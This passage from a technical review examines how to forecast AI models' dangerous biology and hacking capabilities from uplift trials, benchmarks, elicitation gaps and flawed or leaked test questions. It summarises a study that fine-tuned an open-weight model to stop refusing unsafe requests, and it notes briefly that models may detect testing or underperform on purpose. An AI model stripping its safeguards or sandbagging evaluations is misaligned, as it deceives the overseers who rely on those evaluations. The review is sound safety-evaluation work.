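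Partial progress gives a clearer sign of uplift. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of model users than of other participants reached the step. Models seem to have helped people start and get further, without helping many more finish within eight weeks.

Before the results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of model users and 12% of the other participants would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high, but the predicted uplift, 27 / 12 = 2.25, is inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence that they underestimated how hard the work was, but only weak evidence that they overestimated the benefit of AI. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

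One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by working with their hands. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. If this explanation is right, better models may add little until they can teach practical technique.

The models' own mistakes were also partly responsible. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They studied a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the bench work. The original trial had counted 56 model users as requesting the right materials, but only 12 people completed the task, so poor bench skills appeared to be the main obstacle.

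Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 model users had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 / 29 = 41%, rather than the apparent 12 / 56 = 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

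This allows a rough forecast for a stronger model. Sixty model users requested materials. If all of them had planned correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Perfect planning could not raise the success rate above 41% unless the model also improved people's lab work, so planning scores should predict uplift only up to that limit.

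No comparable bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and cites the same 153-person trial. Even a clear result would not directly show how much risk had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

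### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Developers release models faster than anyone can run eight-week trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using the results of past trials to predict uplift for new models. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

They would then fit a regression to past trials:

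U ≈ constant + β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on a benchmark. The developer would put a new minor version's benchmark scores into the formula to predict its uplift. They would run a new trial with human participants only as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold set in advance.

In this regression, a whole trial supplies only one data point. A formula with three benchmarks has four unknown values, so it needs at least five trials before its fit can show any error, and many more for a reliable forecast. The trials would have to use the same tasks and similar participants, with models of clearly different ability. Otherwise, better results could come from an easier task rather than a better model.

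Each trial result would also need to correspond to one identifiable model. In the 153-person trial, participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. This was realistic, but the result of 0.79 can't be matched to any one model's benchmark scores. Future trials could assign each participant one model at random, which would provide several data points per trial but leave fewer people in each group.

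Random error is the larger problem. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of concern, such as a fivefold one. The 153-person trial was informative by that standard, because its interval excludes a fivefold uplift. A regression has to measure how uplift differs between trials, which is harder. If a new generation of models doubled the uplift, two trials with completion rates as low as these would need roughly a thousand participants each to have a 50% chance of detecting the change. Measuring partial progress would reduce that number, since many more people complete the early steps.

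U is also hard to extrapolate because it is a ratio. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but a regression cannot use an infinite value. If some people succeed without the model, U has a ceiling. In the internet group, 55% of participants grew cells successfully, so U on that task could not exceed about 1.8 (1 / 0.55), however good the model. A straight line fitted to U would eventually predict impossible values. A better method would be to predict the success rates with and without the model separately, using a curve that stays between 0% and 100%.

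Even a well-fitted formula would predict uplift only on the trial's tasks, which are safe substitutes for the harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking first that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. That is a low bar, because at an R² of 0.25 the typical error is still √0.75 ≈ 87% as large as if the analyst ignored the substitute and always guessed the average.

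### How training data can break the link

Correlations between general and hazardous ability come from models trained mostly on broadly similar text, but a developer can remove hazardous text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The models had the same design and amount of training text, so differences in their knowledge can be attributed to the filter.

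The simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms associated with hazardous biology, which took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Some of these were harmless biology texts, so another version used a small language model to sort out which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. Filtering with both steps added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

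The unfiltered model answered about 50% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The filtered models scored low on hazardous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP's four-option questions, so filtering could lower the score by at most about 25 points. A drop of that size, though small on many benchmarks, would remove nearly everything the model had appeared to know.

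In the loading equation, filtering lowered the domain-specific factor and left the general factor unchanged. A forecast from general benchmarks would therefore have predicted the same hazardous score for the filtered and unfiltered models. Further training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text did not easily close the gap between them and the unfiltered models.

However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt, and a search tool might supply the same kind of information. Filtering may therefore lower a model's score on a written test much more than its performance on a planning task with web access, such as two of the three tasks in ABC-Bench. An analyst who used a filtered model's written score to predict its planning skill could seriously underestimate that skill.

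Outsiders usually do not know what a developer removed from or added to a model's training data. Suppose that unfiltered models of a certain general ability score 50% on a hazardous test and filtered ones score 30%, and that a fifth of the models in the analyst's data are filtered. A forecast based on the average would be 46%, which is 4 points too low for an unfiltered model and 16 points too high for a filtered one. Collecting more models would make the average more precise without reducing either error.

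Forecasts based on general ability can also be too low, which is the more dangerous error. A developer that trains a model heavily on biology may give it far more hazardous knowledge than its general score would imply, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised for biology make significantly fewer errors in designing protocols and analysing genetic sequences than one would expect from the models in their trial. A forecast from general ability is therefore an estimate for a model with typical training data, and cannot establish that a particular model is safe.

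Testers should therefore give any model with undisclosed training data at least a few dozen well-chosen biology questions. Developers could also disclose whether they filtered hazardous text or added specialised biological data, without publishing the text. If a model scores unexpectedly low, testers still have to run it with search tools before concluding that it could not help someone develop a weapon.

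## When tests understate what a model can do

A model that fails a biology test from memory may pass it with a search tool. Other models fail because the tester stopped them too early, gave them a poor prompt or used a version that refuses dangerous questions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scored in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools, compute or fine-tuning:

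measured ability = true ability − gap(model, tools, budget)

The gap depends on the three things in brackets. The budget is the amount of text, time or money that a model may use on a task. True ability here means the most that anyone could get out of the model. Nobody can observe that directly, so testers try harder to get a better result and see how much the score rises. The gap was at least as large as that rise.

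### How the gap affects a forecast

Suppose true hacking ability rises by one unit with each model generation. The table shows what testers would measure under two invented gaps. The last row is the forecast from a straight line through the first three models.

| Generation | True ability | Measured, constant gap of 0.5 | Measured, gap of 20% of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
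| Second | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Third | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Fourth (forecast) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

If the gap is constant, the line has the right slope but every ability is 0.5 too low. An ability scale has no natural zero, so this shift does not affect predictions of how the next model will do in the same test setup. It does affect forecasts about an attacker with better tools, but testers could correct these by measuring the gap on one model and adding it to the forecast for every other model.

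A gap that grows with ability flattens the line. Measured ability rises by only 0.8 per generation, so the forecast for the fourth model is 3.2 when its true ability is 4. On a hazardous item with difficulty 4 and discrimination 1.5, the forecast success rate would be 23%, but the true rate would be 50%. If testers measured the gap on the first model and added 0.2, the forecast would rise only to 29%. They would have to measure the gap on several models, including the strongest, to notice that it is growing. A gap that shrinks with ability makes the line too steep, and forecasts far enough ahead will be too high.

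The errors are harder to predict when the setup varies between models. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points when its reasoning budget went from low to high, while GPT-5.4 stayed within 3.7 points across all three settings. An analyst could mistake those 23.6 points for a difference in ability if the table of scores doesn't record the reasoning budget.

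### Token limits and repeated attempts

AISI's hacking tests understate ability more for more capable models. To estimate how fast time horizons double, AISI uses self-contained tasks and limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably improve with more, especially for recent models, which gain most from larger budgets.

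AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, measured in doublings per year. At that rate, a year of progress that looked sixfold at the smaller budget would be about 18-fold at the larger one.

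The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and found that doubling the time a human needs multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. A token limit doesn't lower a weak model's score on a ten-hour task that it would fail with any number of tokens, but a strong model may run out of tokens on a task it could have solved. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

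Even 50 million tokens may be too few to show the best a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at that limit. The paper also tests six models on five benchmarks outside security, with larger budgets than testers usually allow. The models could submit several answers, and any correct one counted.

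| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

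The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software benchmarks probably gained little because their usual budgets are already large. But HealthBench scores hardly changed even with 600 times as many tokens. According to AISI, this is because extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, a token limit lowers hacking scores more than scores on written biology tests, and an index that combines the two mixes scores that understate ability by quite different amounts.

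McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models tended to gain less from the extra attempts on all five benchmarks. So tests that allow too few attempts may understate stronger models less, while tests that stop each attempt too early understate them more. Counting the best of ten is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. It is less reasonable for a laboratory protocol, since trying ten versions could take months.

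One very long attempt can also waste a large budget. On a packing puzzle in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones.

A model that hits a limit may not do better with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet the testers concluded that allowing 5 million tokens offered almost no additional benefit. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) notes that a score at a single budget is enough for most purposes if performance levels off at a fairly low budget. Testers can only find out whether it has levelled off by trying larger budgets.

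### Separating the model from its scaffold

A language model that acts over many steps needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools and instructions and keeps track of its work. Leaderboards often list models with different scaffolds, so a high score may come from a strong model or from a good scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, separate the two by adding one term to the basic item response model:

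P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + s − b)))

Here m is the language model's ability, s is the scaffold's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The researchers could estimate m and s separately because the same models and scaffolds appear in different combinations on public coding leaderboards.

To test the formula, they held out combinations whose two parts both appeared elsewhere in the data, and predicted which tasks each combination would solve. A randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on TerminalBench, compared with 85% and 84% for predictions based only on each task's average success rate. In another test, the sum of m and s estimated a new combination's ability about as accurately as running it on ten random tasks.

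The formula cannot predict results for a language model or scaffold that is missing from the data, so a forecaster would first need some results for a new model, preferably with a familiar scaffold. The formula also assumes that changing the scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability, so the part of the elicitation gap that comes from a poor scaffold is constant across models, which is the less harmful kind of gap. Ge and colleagues warn that this assumption may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

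In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this.

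The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it drops to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the difference may come from the tool. Starace ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, which is not how a determined attacker would use them.

Differences in percentage points can also mislead about whether a gap is growing. On a task of difficulty 2, replacing a scaffold of ability 0.2 with one of ability 0.9 raises the chance of success from 31% to 48% for a language model of ability 1, and from 90% to 95% for a model of ability 4. The switch adds 0.7 units of ability in both cases, but the gain in percentage points is much smaller for the stronger model. This may explain part of the result in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where scaffolds built by strong models helped weaker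 models a lot, but helped less as those weaker models improved.

A specialised scaffold is not always better than a simple one. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Opus 4.5 did not have a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with a default scaffold, and neither did GPT-5 with Codex.

When the gap is large, it can move a forecast by years. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, the low forecast was based on results with the researchers' own simple scaffold, and the high forecast on the best results from the public leaderboard. The predicted scores for January 2026 were 54% and 87%. Models would reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation.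 On Cybench, the two dates were only six months apart, December 2026 and June 2027.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to estimate the worst case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and optimise it for harmful tasks, so a modified model can score higher than the released version. OpenAI tried to estimate the highest score such users could reach with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025.

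In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

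They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both domains. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology comparison also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point above o3 |
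| OpenAI's three other biology tests | Below o3 |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Similar to o3, and about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3, and within the margin of error of the original gpt-oss |
| Five simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

The gap was much larger in biology than in hacking. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change could help much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely produced anything useful. It failed those tests mostly for general reasons,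 such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. An analyst who measured the gap in biology and applied it to hacking would have greatly overestimated the model's hacking ability.

For a similar reason, Bowen and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without their safeguards, because a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who gets around those safeguards.

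Repeated attempts could raise the hacking score, but only slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching open-source code on a private computer. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

One comparison in the study supports forecasting from general ability. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-oss scored about the same on general benchmarks. After similar training to remove refusals, they also scored about the same on biology, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that some apparent departures from the general factor come from differences in elicitation.

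OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either domain. It is hard for outsiders to check how close the model came. OpenAI did not share the thresholds with METR (2025), which reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days.

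The study probably still underestimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple scaffolds, so they say a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. They also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, and may therefore have overstated how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available. Models may also detect that they are being tested, or underperform for other reasons, which makes estimates of their ability too low by an unknown amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound on what a model might do.

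### What it costs to measure the gap

Longer runs are fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10, and the highest at under $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a shorter test would miss those successes.

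However, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's score, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Testers could save money by extrapolating from cheaper runs. If a model solved 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 24% with 5 million, they would predict about 37% at 50 million. But some models' scores level off, and testers can't tell from a short run where that will happen. AISI is still developing methods for making these forecasts.

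Comparing scaffolds multiplies the number of runs. Starace's design called for 6,255 runs, and repeating it at three budgets would take almost 19,000. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one set of 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. At that price the larger design would cost about $35,000, though runs on hard tasks with large budgets would cost considerably more. The scaffold formula could reduce the cost, because 20 language models and 10 scaffolds make 200 combinations to test but only 30 abilities to estimate.

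Fine-tuning for the worst case is much more expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions on computing, and they needed specialist data, some of which a novice could not have put together. It also produces a more dangerous model, which the developer has to keep secure. Few developers could repeat this for every release, so a forecaster may have to use the gap between scores before and after fine-tuning from an older model. That estimate will be too small if the gap grows as models become more capable.

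It takes less work to use the variation in existing scores. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) fits a curve to the upper edge of the scores that models reach at each level of training compute, rather than to the average. Poorly elicited models then have little effect on the curve, as long as someone has elicited a similar model well. At the frontier, there may be only one or two models at a given level of compute. If nobody has tested them with good tools and a large budget, the upper edge will also be too low.

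## Leaked, faulty and exhausted test questions

Even a well-elicited model can get a misleading score if the questions are bad. Some questions or their answers end up in the model's training data (contamination), which makes the model look stronger than it is. Some have wrong official answers or no solution. Others become so easy that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them (saturation). Faulty and exhausted questions mostly hide the strength of the best models.

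### How memorised answers change a forecast

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test's items and would solve 40% of the rest. Its score is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%

If the items are all equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1.5, the error in the ability estimate is the change in log-odds divided by the discrimination:

(ln(0.52 / 0.48) − ln(0.40 / 0.60)) / 1.5 ≈ 0.32

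Leaked questions affect a hazard forecast differently depending on which models have seen them. In the invented example below, a model's hazardous ability equals its true general ability. The analyst fits a line to three older models with true abilities of 0, 1 and 2, then forecasts a new model whose true ability is 3. The last column shows the forecast chance that the new model solves a hazardous item with difficulty 4 and discrimination 1.5.

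| Who has seen leaked questions | Estimates for older models | Estimate for new model | Forecast hazardous ability | Chance on hazardous item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 18% |
| Only the new model | 0, 1, 2 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 27% |
| Older models, increasingly | 0, 1.32, 2.64 | 3 | 2.27 | 7% |
| All models, increasingly | 0, 1.32, 2.64 | 3.96 | 3 | 18% |

Leaked questions make the forecast too high when only the new model has memorised answers. They make it too low when the leaks are in the older models' results, because those models' apparent ability rose faster than their hazardous ability, which makes the fitted line too flat. Switching only the new model to fresh questions can therefore make the forecast worse. If leaks keep growing at the same rate, the two errors cancel.

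Leaks unrelated to ability also flatten the line, because they add noise to the estimates. If true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the leaks add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.32, the slope drops by about 9%.

### Public and private tests

If developers train on leaked questions, their models should do better on public tests than on private ones. A comparison of open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks found such a pattern. Open models first reached a given score about 4 to 6 months after closed models on the nine public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months after them on the eight private ones. Forecasts of when an open model will become hazardous could therefore be several months too early if they are based on public scores.

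The difference has other possible explanations. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a poor hosting setup can lower a model's score. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models may simply be worse at reasoning. Some private questions have also been exposed to developers of closed models, which would raise those models' scores and widen the gap.

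The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On tests that CAISI had chosen in advance, the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, so poor hosting is an unlikely explanation for this gap.

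V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two non-public tests and was within five points on six public ones. But it trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, so leaked questions probably don't explain the whole difference between the public and non-public results. Both models also scored above 90% on the three public mathematics tests, which left little room for a gap.

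The hacking result shows how this could distort a hazard forecast. An analyst who trusted DeepSeek's results would have expected V4 Pro to match Opus 4.6's 46% on the hacking challenges. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32% by applying item response theory to results from a sample of the challenges.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model trailed the older Opus 4.6 by about 4 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by about 18 points on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

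### Inflation in developers' own scores

The average gap between developers' scores and outside measurements seems small. Donahue cites earlier research on 180 pairs of scores, in which developers over-reported by an average of 1.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.58 to 1.74). Some of the difference may be due to elicitation rather than leaks or dishonesty. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

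An extra 1.13 percentage points raises the ability estimate most when a model's score is already near the top of a test. With a discrimination of 1.5, the estimate rises by 0.03 for a model that should have scored 50%, and by 0.15 for one that should have scored 94%. Frontier models often score that high on standard benchmarks, so the inflation is largest for the models from which the forecast starts.

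Donahue also found that IRT scores based on developers' results differed from those based on third-party results by about 6 to 11 points. Much of that gap may come from the choice of benchmarks rather than inflated results. But Claude Mythos Preview was less than ten points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Donahue's scale, so comparing one model's developer-based score with the other's third-party score could roughly double that lead or erase it.

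### Finding leaked questions

The most direct way to find a leak is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders rarely have that data, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. Other methods examine the model. Membership inference checks the model's word probabilities for signs that it was trained on a text. Developers can also put a unique string, called a canary, in a benchmark and check whether a model can reproduce it.

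Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, but one that memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase. They checked the method on small Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. The method flagged six of the eight test-trained models. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage on the originals.

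The comparison with a clean model was essential because rewording could itself make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points. The method also missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a further comparison with newly written questions detected them.

Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models on four benchmarks. Model rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Models scored clearly higher on the original questions than on both the paraphrased and the new ones in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

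These results support rankings more strongly than hazard forecasts. The method measures each model relative to the others, so it cannot detect a leak that helped all of them equally. The models are also from older families such as Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, and later research suggests that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation from tests of this kind. A developer may also train a model on many questions that resemble a benchmark's but are not copied from it. That model would do as well on paraphrased questions as on the originals, yet do worse on a private test of a different style, which could reconcile these results with the gap between public and private test scores.

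Judging whether a single question has leaked is harder. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs of contamination in a model's internal activity, but these signals are too noisy to judge individual questions. It instead compares accuracy on the quarter of questions with the strongest signal and the quarter with the weakest. The two groups must be similarly difficult, because easy questions are probably more likely to recur online and an analyst could otherwise mistake easiness for a leak.

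Item response theory gives some protection against leaked questions even when nobody has identified them. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, found that contaminated items had lower difficulty and discrimination. The two-parameter model gives less weight to answers on low-discrimination items, so leaked items should distort its estimates less. The one-parameter model that CAISI uses lacks this protection.

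### Questions with wrong answers

When a question's official answer is wrong, stronger models tend to disagree with it more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They had answers from 114 models and used a formula with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

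Here d is the chance that an extremely able model gives the official answer. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that agreement with the official answer rises with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it falls. They flagged an item if the version with d at 0 made the models' actual answers more probable.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could fit. One flagged question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The official answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. A later benchmark had copied this error from GSM8K. Other flagged items had several defensible answers, or official answers that an automatic rule had chosen badly.

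GPT-5.4, rather than outside experts, checked the flags. It labelled each item after reading other models' arguments for and against the official answer. By its labels, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong official answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most strongly flagged items, 95% of those that weren't debatable had a wrong official answer. Land and Bikel also reviewed the strongest flags by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes labelled a debatable official answer as correct.

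The main weakness is that strong models can share a mistake, which will trigger the flag, and another strong model may confirm it. Land and Bikel did not feel able to judge the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which experts had written and checked, so they assumed that all the official answers were right. The method still flagged six questions, on which weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on the same plausible alternative. Difficult questions about virology or chemistry could easily produce this pattern, so a developer who deleted every flagged item might remove some of the best questions in a test of dangerous capabilities.

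In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions in nine benchmarks. If one trait drives success on a test, models that solve one question should be more likely to solve the others. The researchers picked the 50 questions on each benchmark that departed most from this pattern. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the mathematics questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 questions were flawed. For a set that included chemistry and computer security, the subjects closest to hazardous capabilities, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

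Some of the faults were in the grading, such as a program that marked "$7" as correct and "$7.00" as wrong. Faults like these can affect some models far more than others. DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after other researchers corrected the benchmark.

Faulty items lower ability estimates most for strong models. Suppose 10% of a test's official answers are wrong and no model matches them. With a discrimination of 1.5, the ability estimate is 0.11 too low for a model that solves 40% of the valid items, and 0.50 too low for one that solves 90%. Progress then seems to slow as models improve, and a forecaster who extends the trend will expect dangerous abilities later than they appear.

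A question that no model answers correctly may be very hard or faulty, and an analyst cannot tell which from the scores alone. Land and Bikel inspected 27 items on which all the general-purpose models disagreed with the official answer. They judged 22 of the official answers wrong and the other five debatable. Tests of dangerous capabilities often include tasks that every model fails, so someone has to confirm that those tasks are solvable before an analyst treats the failures as evidence of safety.

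An audit of a test for hazardous capabilities may also include too few models to work well. When Land and Bikel cut their group from 114 models to 15, the share of the 100 strongest flags that were real errors fell from 98% to 85%. With seven models, it was 71%.

Errors in a test's answer key can help reveal leaks, because a model that keeps giving the wrong official answers may have learned them from the test. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the flagged answers on one group of benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not inspect its training data, and the developer may have tuned the model to these benchmarks without using their questions.

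### Why a perfect score has no best estimate

In the earlier worked example, a model that solved all four items would have had no finite maximum-likelihood ability. The reason lies in how the logarithm of the probability of its answers changes with ability:

slope = sum of a × (1 − P) over all items

Every term is positive at every ability, so the probability of a perfect score keeps rising with ability and never peaks. For those four items, with difficulties from −1 to 2, it is 77% at an ability of 3, 98.6% at 5 and 99.98% at 8. A perfect score therefore sets no upper limit on ability, but it does rule out low abilities, since a model with an ability of 0.85 would solve all four items only 5% of the time.

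Analysts can get a finite estimate by penalizing extreme values, as Xiao and Cheng did, but the estimate then depends on the penalty. If an analyst assumes that abilities are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after four correct answers is about 1.6, and the forecast chance of solving the hazardous item of difficulty 4 is 3%. With a standard deviation of 2, the same answers give a most probable ability of about 2.5 and a forecast chance of 10%.

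Perfect scores are no longer rare. In CAISI's July report, GPT-5.5 scored 100.0% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems, with a standard error of 0.0. Its success rate on similar problems is less certain than that error suggests, because a model that solves 90% of them would still have about a 4% chance of solving 30 in a row. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability it tried on a hacking test of 405 smart contracts. The result shows that the model is very capable at this task, but the test cannot measure how much the next model improves.

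### Ceilings below 100%

A test can also be saturated at a score well below 100%, if some of its tasks are impossible. Epoch AI corrected for this in two of the benchmarks behind its index of hacking ability by dividing each score by an estimated ceiling:

corrected score = reported score / ceiling

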